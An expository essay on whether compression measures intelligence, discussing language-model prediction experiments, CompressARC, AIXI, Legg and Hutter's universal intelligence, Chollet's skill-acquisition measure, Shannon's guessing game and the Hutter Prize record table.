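A language model can also learn while it reads, without changing its weights. Suppose a passage lists words with their reversals: "cat, tac; dog, god; sun, nus". The model predicts the first reversal poorly, but predicts the later ones better as it picks up the rule. Its total surprise over the passage is the length of a prequential code, like the one for a training run, except that here the trained network is learning from its context.

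Elmoznino and colleagues drew this connection in *In-context learning and Occam's razor*. Pretraining shortens this code for a huge number of passages, so it favours networks that can learn a rule from few examples. The paper concludes that training on next-token loss reduces both the network's errors on the context and the complexity of the model it implicitly learns from that context.

This is the best reason to expect ordinary pretraining to produce something like the ideal predictor. However, "simple" here means quick for that network to learn, and a network quickly learns what is common in its training data. A reversed word may be simple for a model trained on many word games and complicated for one that wasn't, although the shortest program that produces the word is the same for both.

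The ideal predictor also bases each prediction on everything it has seen, so it doesn't have to select what to remember. A language model can store a fact in its weights or find it in the context. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models with 20 million to 750 million weights on 10 billion tokens of books, varying how much preceding text the models could use. More context helped up to about 2,000 tokens. Beyond that, it made the models worse at language-understanding tests and at multiple-choice questions that came without supporting text. The researchers attribute this to models storing less information in their weights when they can usually find it in the context.

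### Testing existing models on streams of digits

Zenil and colleagues also tested whether existing language models behave like a mixture of programs. They used 26 versions of models from five families, including Qwen and Gemma, with 0.8 to 35 billion weights. The models had to predict streams of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The researchers defined a class of 177,591 programs for these streams, small enough to calculate the mixture exactly.

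| What the program does | Number of programs | Length of each |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats one digit | 3 | 3.6 bits |
| Repeats a block of two to five digits | 360 | 6.2 to 12.3 bits |
| Chooses each digit from the previous one | 81 | 9.3 bits |
| Chooses each digit from the previous two | 177,147 | 20.4 bits |

Each program's weight depends on its length, as in Solomonoff's mixture, so a program that repeats one digit has about 117,000 times the weight of a program from the last row.

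The test compares each model with a simple predictor called the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, or KT code, which is closely related to the learning rule for As and Bs in an earlier section. The KT code bases its predictions only on how often each digit has occurred so far, regardless of their order. If a mixture includes the KT code with a weight of 0.10, then by the dominance bound it needs at most log₂ 10, or 3.32, more bits than the KT code to encode any stream. The researchers built such a mixture, and the largest gap was 3.316 bits.

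None of the 26 language models stayed within 3.32 bits of the KT code. After 24 digits of each model's worst stream, the best model trailed the code by 4.5 bits, the median model by 36.5 bits and the worst by 128 bits.

These are large deficits. A predictor that never learns, and always gives each digit a probability of 1/3, has a loss of 38 bits on any 24 digits. The KT code in its standard form has a loss of at least 5.6 bits, even if all the digits are the same, so the predictor that never learns can trail it by at most about 32 bits. On its worst stream, the median language model trailed the KT code by more than that, which it could only do by making confident predictions that were wrong.

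The 3.32-bit limit applies to the mixture the researchers built, not to Solomonoff's predictor. Solomonoff's mixture also contains the KT code, but with a weight that depends on the length of the code's program. If that program takes 100 bits on the chosen computer, the guarantee allows a deficit of up to 100 bits, and the median model's deficit is well below that. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a language model could stay within a limit larger than 3.32 bits.

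They therefore extended the streams to 256 digits for some of the models, to see whether the deficit stopped growing. It did for the three models nearest the limit. A Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights stayed between 6.7 and 8.3 bits behind from the 96th digit onwards, and the other two settled at up to 13 bits. The deficit kept growing for three other models, which counts against them more than the 3.32-bit comparison does, although 256 digits are too few to rule out a much larger limit.

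A network that the researchers trained on sequences from the class also did badly, trailing the KT code by 112 bits. The training data may explain this, because the class contains only rigid patterns. A mixture of its 177,591 programs without the KT code would give probability zero to any stream that fits none of these patterns. A network that learned this mixture perfectly would therefore trail the KT code by infinitely many bits on this test.

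Another test was whether any mixture of the programs in the class, however weighted, could produce the language models' predictions. No mixture could in 80 of 91 comparisons, and the measurements were too noisy to tell in the other 11. But this shows only that the models gave some probability to continuations that no program in the class would print, as any model that also allows for other kinds of sequence will do.

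The researchers also found no clear effect of model size. They used a scale where 0 means that losses depend on program length as they do for the mixture, and 1 means that they behave as they do for the KT code. As the models got larger, scores fell from 1.42 to 0.08 for Qwen3.5 but rose from 0.70 to 1.63 for Gemma. Putting a space after each digit removed most of the trend in the smaller Qwen models and moved one Gemma model's score from 2.47 to −1.74. The measure is too sensitive to formatting to support a conclusion in either direction. Further training on instructions or reasoning changed the results little in the two families where the researchers could compare.

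The way the researchers read the models' predictions adds to the uncertainty. They kept only the probabilities of the three digits and scaled them up to add to 1, which for one model meant discarding 83% of the total probability. The three models whose deficits settled were among those that lost the most probability in this step.

Any such test also depends on the choice of programs. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) uses a different reference, built from all programs up to a certain length. Its ranking of sequences by complexity is similar across several families of computer, but it remains untested whether the ideal predictions would also be similar.

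So the experiment shows that these models don't have this mixture's guarantee when they are used to predict bare digits. It doesn't show that they are poor approximations on text. Documents containing only 0s, 1s and 2s are rare in a language model's training data, and Li and Teng's theorem allows large errors on rare sources even when the average error is tiny. Zenil and colleagues limit their claims to this class and this way of presenting the digits.

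The paper also promotes an alternative, the Coding Theorem Method, which Zenil helped to develop. The method runs large numbers of small programs and counts how often each output appears. In another experiment, the researchers gave several predictors the first 16 bits of each of 48 sequences and had them predict the next 64. A small Transformer trained only on those 16 bits got 54% right. Methods that searched a list of 11,250 candidate rules, which included the correct one, got between 64% and 75%. The method that got 75% gave equal weight to all the rules that fitted, while weighting the rules by program length gave 65%. The advantage over the Transformer therefore came from having a list that contained the correct rule. The preference for short programs, which is the distinctive part of Solomonoff's method, made the predictions worse.

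### Searching for a short description

A system can also look for a short program directly, instead of predicting one symbol at a time. In *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025), Yoran and colleagues gave language models sequences and asked for the shortest program that prints each one. The sequences came from audio, text, DNA and randomly generated programs. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, two leading models of 2024, did poorly on both the natural and the artificial sequences. Smaller models trained for the task compressed the artificial sequences better than earlier methods had, but the improvement carried over poorly to real data.

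The test measures how well a model writes short programs, which is a different skill from prediction. A mixture can predict well without being able to output any of the programs in it, just as a fluent speaker may be unable to state the rules of grammar. And a model that writes excellent programs might not use them when it predicts the next token. Poor results from 2024 models are therefore weak evidence of whether their predictions resemble Solomonoff's. Those results also don't show how well newer models can write short programs.

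In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) search for a short description to solve puzzles, without using a language model. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, every object moves one pixel to the right.

Their system, CompressARC, starts a new network with random weights for each puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone. The network turns random numbers into colour probabilities for every pixel of every grid, including the missing one. Training minimises the sum of two code lengths:

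bits to specify the random numbers + surprise of the known grids.

The first term, a KL divergence, is zero if the network can work with any random numbers and grows as it needs more specific ones. The second term is the log loss on the colours the puzzle shows. The missing grid adds nothing to the sum, so the network can fill it in any way. If the network has found a rule that describes the known grids in few bits, applying that rule to the missing grid tends to give the right answer.

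A search through programs would take far too long, but both terms change smoothly with the network's weights, so ordinary training can reduce them. After 2,000 training steps, or about 20 minutes per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20% of the puzzles in the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1. It solved about 4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Systems based on language models reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 and have since done better, but only after training on vast amounts of data.

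CompressARC's network design uses knowledge from outside the puzzle. Liao and Gu built the network to treat rotations, reflections, swapped colours and reordered examples alike, and gave it operations such as shifting a picture by one pixel. They used the training puzzles to help choose this design. A standard image network without these features, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved only 0.75% of puzzles. That network also had a different training objective, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from compression and how much from the design.

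The loss also covers only part of the code length. It includes the bits for the random numbers and the known grids but treats the rest of the program, including the network's 76,000 weights, as a constant. At 16 bits each, the weights would take 1.2 million bits, while even eight grids of the largest size take only about 24,000 bits to write out colour by colour. CompressARC therefore shows that minimising part of a description length can be enough to find a puzzle's rule, even when the whole description is much longer than the puzzle.

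## The case that compression is, or measures, intelligence

CompressARC solved some of its puzzles by finding short descriptions of coloured grids, and solving unfamiliar puzzles is part of what people usually mean by intelligence. Some researchers believe that compression and intelligence are closely tied in general, which can mean three different things:

- Identity: compression is intelligence.
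- Sufficiency: a good enough compressor would be intelligent.
- Measurement: how well systems compress shows which of them are more intelligent.

If the identity thesis is true, so are the other two. But compression could measure intelligence without being sufficient for it, just as a vocabulary test may measure general ability even though knowing many words isn't enough for general ability. Compression could also be sufficient for intelligence without being a good measure of it, if intelligence were required only for nearly perfect compression and the differences among existing compressors came from memory and clever programming.

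*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) quotes the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's dictum that "comprehension is compression", which is the identity thesis applied to understanding. The Hutter Prize website, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, endorses the other two theses, claiming that lossless compression implies artificial intelligence and that compression ratios can be regarded as measures of intelligence. It describes intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and names compression and the maximisation of utility as two key concepts for a formal definition, so it doesn't equate intelligence with compression.

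### Letter series graded by complexity

In 1998, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado proposed an intelligence test based on program length, which became known as the C-Test. Its premise is that intelligence is the ability to deal with complexity, a common view among psychologists who believe in a general factor of intelligence. Levin's version of Kolmogorov complexity, which counts running time as well as program length, gives each letter series a complexity that a computer can calculate. A tester can therefore grade the series by complexity and see how complex a series a person or program can handle.

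Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) reprints some of the questions. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. Every other letter, starting with the first, moves back one place in the alphabet (a, z, y, x), and the rest move forward two (a, c, e), so the next letter is g. Each question has one explanation that is much simpler than the rest, which makes the answer unambiguous and less dependent on the choice of universal computer.

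Legg and Hutter report that the C-Test gave intuitively reasonable results when people took it. This supports using it to compare people, but a machine might do well on it with nothing except algorithms for letter series. Legg and Hutter make the same objection to giving machines ordinary IQ tests. Their main criticism of the C-Test is that the test-taker only has to work out a fixed pattern and never has to act.

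### AIXI

The Hutter Prize website's argument does include action. It has four steps:

1. Better compression means better prediction.
2. Predicting the environment well is the key to acting well.
3. Given the predictions, decision theory determines the best action.
4. Intelligence is the ability to act well, in the sense of achieving goals in many environments.

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, puts these steps into one equation. The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle k, the agent chooses an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, which is a number. The agent's last cycle is m. Let W be the weight of one possible history of observations and rewards:

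W = Σ 2^(−length(q)), over all programs q that print o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ when given the actions a₁ … aₘ.

AIXI then chooses

aₖ = arg max[aₖ] Σ[oₖrₖ] … max[aₘ] Σ[oₘrₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) × W.

The square brackets show what each maximum or sum ranges over, and "arg max" means the action that makes everything after it as large as possible. All the prediction is in W, which is Solomonoff's ideal predictor with the agent's actions as an extra input. The rewards in the round brackets define the agent's goal. The alternating maxima and sums represent the agent's planning. At each future step, it assumes it will choose its best action and averages over what the environment might do.

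Suppose AIXI has one action left and only two programs fit everything it has seen. If the first program is correct, the left button gives a reward of 0.2 and the right button gives nothing. If the second is correct, the left button gives nothing and the right button gives a reward of 1. The first program is 10 bits long and the second is 12, so the first is four times as likely, which makes their probabilities 80% and 20%. The expected reward is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the left button and 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 for the right. AIXI therefore presses the right button, even though it has an 80% chance of getting no reward.

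Legg and Hutter illustrate planning with a playground slide. In the first two cycles, an agent can rest at the bottom for rewards of 1/32 and 1/64, or climb for no reward and then slide down for 1/4. An agent that looks only at the next reward will keep resting, even if it predicts every reward perfectly.

The third step of the argument hides most of the difficulty. The rules of chess fit into a short program that predicts with certainty which position follows any move. Someone who knows only the rules still plays badly, because the hard part is searching through the possible continuations. Every real agent has this problem, but AIXI doesn't because its definition allows unlimited computation. AIXI also needs to predict what would follow each action it might take, including actions nobody has tried, whereas compressing a recorded text only requires predicting what comes next in that text.

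### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a score for any agent, which they call universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), over all environments μ in E.

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
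- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.

The limit on total reward replaces the usual discounting, in which a reward counts for a fixed fraction less with each cycle of delay. If that fraction is 5%, the agent plans only about 20 cycles ahead, and whatever the fraction, some tasks require planning further ahead than it allows.

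The score strongly favours flexibility. If describing chess takes 10,000 bits, perfect play adds at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to the total, a number with about 3,000 zeros after the decimal point. A 10-bit environment in which one button gives a reward and another doesn't has a weight of about 0.001. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded will do better there than one that only plays chess. Legg and Hutter therefore rank such a simple learner above Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. The same weights mean that performance on complicated tasks barely affects the score, and those tasks include most of what people use their intelligence for. Legg and Hutter suggest that a human might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms.

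Compression appears in the formula only in K(μ), which weights the environments. The formula doesn't require the agent to compress or predict, but the agent needs to predict to score well because it doesn't know which environment it is in. AIXI has the highest possible score, which is the strongest formal link between compression and intelligence. But Hutter originally derived the measure from an ordering of agents that he had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that a compressor with a planner is the most intelligent agent.

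The weights also need a justification. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, which they consider part of intelligence because IQ tests reward it. After 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their effort to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The IQ example shows that people regard simple answers as intelligent, but not that environments with short programs deserve more weight in a measure of intelligence.

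The choice of universal computer matters more here than it does for prediction. Suppose that, on some computer, a very short program describes a world in which pressing the right button permanently ends all rewards. As long as the left button gives a small reward, AIXI never presses the right one and so never learns whether it would end the rewards. Solomonoff's predictor recovers from bad starting weights because the data arrive whatever it predicts, but an agent's data depend on what it does. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter proved that the ranking of agents by universal intelligence depends entirely on the choice of computer. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple computers would make little difference to highly intelligent machines. That may still be true, but there is no agreed definition of a simple computer.

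The score is also incomputable. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

### A perfect predictor that does nothing

By Legg and Hutter's definition, a machine that predicts everything perfectly but has no goals and takes no actions has almost no intelligence, because it collects only the rewards that come to an agent that does nothing. They write that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". They allow that an agent without goals might be intelligent in an abstract sense, although nobody could observe that intelligence.

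The best reply in defense of compression is that a perfect predictor lacks only a goal and a planner, which someone else could supply. A person who asks it what would follow from each of several actions, and then takes the best one, gets most of the benefit of an intelligent adviser. This reply defends a weaker form of sufficiency, in which adding a few simple parts to a perfect predictor makes it an intelligent agent. It doesn't defend the identity thesis, because the predictor itself still lacks those parts. And as in chess, the planner is simple only if computing time is unlimited.

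### Lookup tables and unlimited time

The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle argued that a machine could seem intelligent in conversation without being intelligent, for instance by looking up its replies in a table. Such a table would be far too large to build, but it is logically possible, and many people feel that a machine using it wouldn't be intelligent.

David Dowe has proposed that a machine taking Turing's test should also have to contain a compressed representation of the subject. This would exclude a lookup table, whose description is as long as its list of replies. Legg and Hutter don't want such a requirement, because they think the inside of a system doesn't matter if it performs well in a wide range of environments. The lookup table is therefore a problem for definitions based on behaviour alone, and one of the better reasons to bring in description length.

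However, description length doesn't rule out a blind search. Given enough time, a short program would find the best description of any text by Levin's measure just by trying every possibility.

Many definitions of intelligence mention limited time or resources. Legg and Hutter consider this either unnecessary or wrong. They argue that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that we wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. But they also say that solving a problem in the very long run might not take much intelligence, since trying a vast number of solutions might be enough.

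These two statements are compatible if "long" refers to the number of interactions with the environment. Agents score high on universal intelligence if they learn from few observations, no matter how much they compute between observations. The blind search is very intelligent by that standard. Anyone who finds this absurd has to limit computing time, and the score then depends on the limit. For example, the compressor that does best when each is allowed an hour per file may not do best when each is allowed a year.

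### Shorthand and Kepler's laws

The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets for two decades, and Johannes Kepler reduced the records to three laws of planetary motion. Queloz and Beckmann compare Kepler with a stenographer who also compresses Brahe's catalogue, by rewriting it in shorthand, but learns nothing about planets.

Suppose each of 10,000 entries takes 60 bits for its wording and 40 bits for the position. Suppose also that Kepler's laws and a description of each orbit predict the position well enough to leave only 10 bits for measurement error. The length of the laws or of the shorthand rules hardly matters when it is spread over so many entries.

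| Method | Wording | Position | Total per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original catalogue | 60 bits | 40 bits | 100 bits |
| Shorthand | 20 bits | 40 bits | 60 bits |
| Kepler's laws | 60 bits | 10 bits | 70 bits |
| Both | 20 bits | 10 bits | 30 bits |

The stenographer's version is shorter than Kepler's, but only Kepler can predict where Venus will be next month. Ranking them by total length therefore puts the wrong person first if we want to know who understands the planets. But compressing this catalogue far enough does require good prediction. No shorthand can save the last 30 bits, so anyone who gets the catalogue down to 30 bits per entry must have found something that predicts planets about as well as Kepler's laws.

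Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression always reflects sensitivity to some structure, but that the amount of compression doesn't show which structure it is. On their account, to understand a subject is to have a mental model of how its parts are related. Such a model makes the subject predictable, and whatever is predictable needs no separate storage. Compression is therefore a result of understanding, or in their words its "representational shadow". On their view, even a program that makes zip files detects real but shallow patterns, such as repeated strings, without representing what the text is about. The question for language models is whether they have learned the structure of the world described in the text or only relations among the words.

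They also distinguish compressing data from having a compact model. A mind that aims to understand minimises

surprise at future data + λ × length of the model,

where λ is the importance of a short model. People need models that fit into memory, that they can explain to earn others' trust, and that they can teach, all of which raises λ. A system trained only for accurate prediction has no such needs, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to predict well with a model too complicated for anyone to follow. If they are right, good compression by a language model may go with a kind of understanding quite unlike Kepler's.

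### Efficiency at acquiring skills

The most influential alternative measures learning directly. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it knows or assumes before it starts), its experience and the difficulty of generalising. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at tasks they weren't prepared for, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

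Chollet argues that skill alone shows little about intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or with data. His example is a table that lists situations and the right response to each. In a new situation, it uses the response for the most similar one stored. With enough data, it could master any video game without getting any better at generalising. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had 45,000 years' worth of practice. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

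Chollet's formal definition of intelligence has much in common with compression. He builds it from algorithmic information theory, the theory of program lengths behind Kolmogorov complexity. Like his definition, a prequential code, in which a model learns as it encodes, favors fast learning. Suppose two learners end up equally good at predicting some labels, but one needs 100 examples and the other needs 10,000. If each uses one extra bit per example until it reaches that skill, the first learner's code is 9,900 bits shorter.

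However, a code length doesn't separate learning from prior knowledge. A model already trained on the same task would need almost no bits, so it would get full credit under a raw compression rate, whereas Chollet's measure would discount the earlier practice. The two approaches therefore differ most for systems trained on enormous amounts of data, such as language models.

Chollet also rejects a single absolute scale for all possible agents. People are almost perfect at finding short routes through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. They handle two-dimensional puzzles well but can hardly do four-dimensional ones. He concludes that human intelligence is general only within a limited range of tasks. He thinks a test should use tasks from that range and assume only knowledge that people are born with, such as that objects persist. The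 ARC-AGI puzzles are designed this way.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that our whole intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the only correct one. In 2019, he thought deep learning systems generalised much as his lookup table does. Systems based on language models have since solved most of the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles. This is evidence against that assessment, but weaker evidence against his definition, because those systems had far more training than any person.

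### People who forget the words

A lossless compressor must reproduce a text exactly, which most people can't do with a page they have just read, even if they understood it perfectly. The Hutter Prize website acknowledges that human brains are probably lossy compressors, but says the contest aims to create rational intelligence, not to imitate the brain. It adds that any lossy compressor can be made lossless by storing a list of its errors.

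A better reply is to test prediction instead of recall. A reader who can't recite a novel can still make good guesses about its next word. To turn those guesses into a compressed file, the reader would have to repeat exactly the same probabilities when decoding, which computers can do but people can't. Log loss measures how good the guesses are without requiring anyone to repeat them.

Part of the objection still holds. A reader who follows an argument perfectly may not know whether the author will write "begin" or "start", and that choice takes as many bits to encode as one that decides the argument. According to the website, all contestants face the same noise. This is true of unpredictable typing errors, but a system could save more bits by learning an author's habits of wording than it loses by missing the argument, as the stenographer did with Brahe's catalogue.

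Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether language models trade off compactness against meaning differently than people do. They used three psychology studies from the 1970s in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted into 34 categories. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. They took each item's embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word, from more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion weights. Words that a model treats as similar tend to have similar embeddings.

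They first used an algorithm to group the embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models reached about 0.55 on average at their best layer. The size of the model made little difference. BERT-large, a model with 340 million weights that learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, reached 0.60, as good as or better than models 100 times larger.

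The models did worse at typicality. The researchers compared how close words such as "robin" and "penguin" were to "bird" with people's ratings of how typical each one is. For most models trained to predict the next token, the correlation was below 0.15, while BERT reached 0.38. These figures describe the embeddings at the input layer, so a model might still answer correctly if asked which bird is more typical.

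To compare compression with meaning, Shani and colleagues scored each grouping by

L = complexity + β × distortion,

with β set to 1. Complexity is the number of bits that an item's cluster reveals about which item it is. Eight items in two clusters of four have a complexity of 1 bit, because knowing the cluster halves the possibilities, while eight separate clusters have a complexity of 3 bits. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its cluster. A lower L means a more compact grouping. The models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. The researchers conclude that language models compress aggressively, whereas people keep categories that look inefficient but support flexible reasoning.

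The method may explain much of this difference. The clustering algorithm, k-means, searches for groups with as little distortion as possible. The human studies produced ratings, not embeddings, so the distances for the human categories must also come from models. In such a space, an algorithm that minimises distance should nearly always score better than categories that people formed for other reasons. L also measures something different from log loss, because grouping words discards the differences between them, which a lossless compressor must keep.

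Shani and colleagues also report that L did not correlate with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They take this as evidence that efficient compression doesn't predict ability. But their two correlation coefficients have opposite signs, −0.20 for the scores and 0.51 for their ranks, so the data are hardly enough to show whether even this kind of compression predicts ability.

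## Text prediction as a test, from Shannon's guessing game to the Hutter Prize

Judging a machine's intelligence by how well it compresses text requires a human score for comparison. Shannon obtained the first one in his 1951 paper on printed English, although he was studying English rather than intelligence.

If 26 letters and a space were all equally likely, each character would take log₂ 27, or 4.75, bits to encode. Using the frequency of each character lowers this to 4.03 bits, using the previous character as well lowers it to 3.32, and using the previous two lowers it to about 3.1. Nobody had tables for much longer contexts, but English speakers know a great deal about which letters follow which, so Shannon measured how well they could guess the next one.

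### Guessing and betting on the next letter

In Shannon's game, a person reads the beginning of a passage and guesses the next character until they get it right. In one passage, which began "There is no reverse on a motorcycle", the subject got 79 of the 102 characters on the first guess, 8 on the second and 3 on the third. Only 8 took more than five guesses.

The guess numbers contain all the information in the passage. Shannon imagined sending them to the guesser's identical twin, who would make the same guesses in the same order. If the next number is 3, the twin's third guess is the right character. The twins correspond to the two copies of a language model in arithmetic coding. The list takes few bits to send because most of the numbers are 1.

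Suppose 80% of characters take one guess, 10% take two, 5% take three and 5% take four. Encoding these numbers by their frequencies takes 1.02 bits per character, so the entropy can't be higher than that. It can be lower, because different texts can produce the same frequencies. In one text, the guesser's first choice may have an 80% chance every time. In another, the guesser may be certain of 70% of the characters, hesitate between two equally likely ones for 10%, and hesitate between four for the other 20%. The guess numbers come out the same, but the average surprise is only 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5 bits. Shannon proved that the entropy can't be lower than in this second case. If qᵢ is the share of characters that take i guesses, the entropy H satisfies

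Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ.

Shannon's main experiment used 100 samples of text. The lower and upper bounds on the entropy were 3.2 and 4.0 bits per character when the guesser had seen no preceding text, and 0.6 and 1.3 bits when the guesser had seen about 100 characters. The lower bound is less reliable because its proof assumes that the guesser always tries characters in their true order of probability. People can't do this, and their extra guesses raise both bounds. The upper bound remains valid, but the true entropy could be below 0.6.

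Guess numbers also leave out how confident the guesser was. Cover and King recovered that information in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (1978) by having people bet. Before each character, the player divides all their money among the 27 possibilities. The stake on the right one pays 27 times its value, and the player loses the rest. Someone who spreads the money evenly never gains or loses. If a player starts with 1 unit and has S after n characters, the estimate is

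log₂ 27 − (log₂ S) / n.

A player who puts 1/2, 9/10 and 1/4 of the money on three successive correct characters ends up with 13.5 × 24.3 × 6.75, or about 2,214 units. The estimate is then 4.75 − 11.11/3 = 1.05 bits per character. A language model that gave those characters the same probabilities would have the same average log loss. Cover and King estimated about 1.3 bits per character. This too is an upper estimate, because people's bets never quite match the true probabilities.

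### A pass mark for machines

Mahoney proposed in 1999 to give machines the same prediction task. A program would compress a standard text, and the result would show how close it came to human predictors, who need roughly one bit per character. Compressors of the time needed considerably more. Unlike Turing's imitation game, this test needs no judge, gives the same result every time and can measure small improvements.

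Mahoney also argued that ideal compression is harder than winning the imitation game. Suppose 60% of people say that they prefer blue to green, and a judge knows this. A machine that always answers "blue" gives the judge 0.74 bits of surprise per answer, while real people give an average of 0.97, so the machine seems more typically human than they do. But it is useless as a predictor of what people say, because it gives "green" zero probability and its loss becomes infinite the first time someone says it. A compressor has to assign the right probability to every answer, including those it would never need to give in conversation.

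The argument is about a perfect compressor, but imperfect ones proved able to reach the human estimates. According to the record table in the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the program decomp8 compressed enwik8 to 1.28 bits per byte in 2009, including the 16,720-byte decompressor. Ten years later, OpenAI reported 0.93 bits per byte on enwik8 for the largest version of GPT-2, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs, but it correctly answered only about 4% of one set of factual questions. If one bit was the threshold for artificial intelligence, GPT-2 met it without being generally competent.

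One reply is that the figures aren't comparable. Shannon's alphabet had 27 characters, whereas enwik8 has capitals, punctuation, numbers, tables, links and XML tags. According to Hutter's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, about a quarter of enwik9 is such "artificial" data. If a quarter of a file takes 0.4 bits per byte because closing tags are easy to predict, and the prose takes 1.1, the average is 0.93. A model could then score below one bit per byte on the whole file but above it on the prose.

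The GPT-2 paper allows a closer comparison because it reports results on text8, a file that reduces Wikipedia to lower-case letters and spaces, the same 27 characters Shannon used. The largest GPT-2 reached 0.98 bits per character, still well below 1.3. The tests also differ in context, since Shannon's subjects saw about 100 characters and GPT-2 could use up to 1,024 tokens.

Another objection is that nobody counted the size of GPT-2. Its 1.5 billion weights take up 3 GB at 16 bits each, 30 times the size of enwik8, so it is impractical for sending one file. The objection is weaker when applied to the comparison with people, because nobody counted the English that Shannon's subjects had already learned either.

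The best way to compare people with models is to give them the same text, as Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues did in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022). In one experiment, people guessed the next token of passages from the web. In the other, they saw two candidate tokens and stated how much more likely one was than the other, and the researchers used these answers to estimate people's log loss. In both, people did consistently worse than even small language models such as the smallest version of GPT-3.

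The comparison was uneven because the models had trained on exactly this task and the people had not. The people also had to put numbers on their uncertainty, which is difficult, and work with tokens, which are unfamiliar units. This unevenness also makes the human score a poor threshold. People use their knowledge of the world in many ways besides predicting the exact next word, so a machine that predicts better than they do may still be worse at those other uses.

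### The Hutter Prize

The Hutter Prize has been a public test of the compression thesis since 2006, though it has no pass mark. Hutter writes on its website that intelligence is hard to define while file sizes are exact numbers, and that anyone who compresses Wikipedia better than the previous winner probably has a smarter program. The contest used enwik8 until 2017 and moved to enwik9 in 2020.

Under the Hutter Prize's current rules, an entrant submits a compression program that turns enwik9 into a self-extracting archive, which is a program that recreates the file without any input. The score is the combined size of the compression program and the archive. Each may use at most 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk space, and neither may use a graphics processor or outside data. The time limit is 70,000 hours divided by the computer's score on a standard speed test, or about 50 hours on one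 core of the organisers' test machines. Entrants may tune their programs to enwik9 even if the programs fail on every other file. They must publish the source code before they receive any money.

The award is

€500,000 × (old record − new record) / old record,

with a minimum improvement of 1%. The fund doesn't shrink after an award, so two people who each take 1% off the record both get about €5,000.

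| File | Date | Program | Total bytes | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enwik8 | March 2006 | paq8f (baseline) | 18,324,887 | 1.47 |
| enwik8 | September 2006 | paq8hp5 | 17,073,018 | 1.37 |
| enwik8 | May 2007 | paq8hp12 | 16,481,655 | 1.32 |
| enwik8 | May 2009 | decomp8 | 15,949,688 | 1.28 |
| enwik8 | November 2017 | phda9 | 15,284,944 | 1.22 |
| enwik9 | July 2019 | phda9v1.8 (baseline) | 116,673,681 | 0.93 |
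| enwik9 | May 2021 | starlit | 115,352,938 | 0.92 |
| enwik9 | July 2023 | fast cmix | 114,156,155 | 0.91 |
| enwik9 | February 2024 | fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | 0.90 |
| enwik9 | September 2024 | fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | 0.89 |
| enwik9 | June 2026 | cmix-lex | 109,671,639 | 0.88 |
| enwik9 | 19 July 2026 | cmix-obias | 108,521,870 | 0.87 |
| enwik9 | 24 July 2026 | fx2-cmix-T | 100,424,672 | 0.80 |

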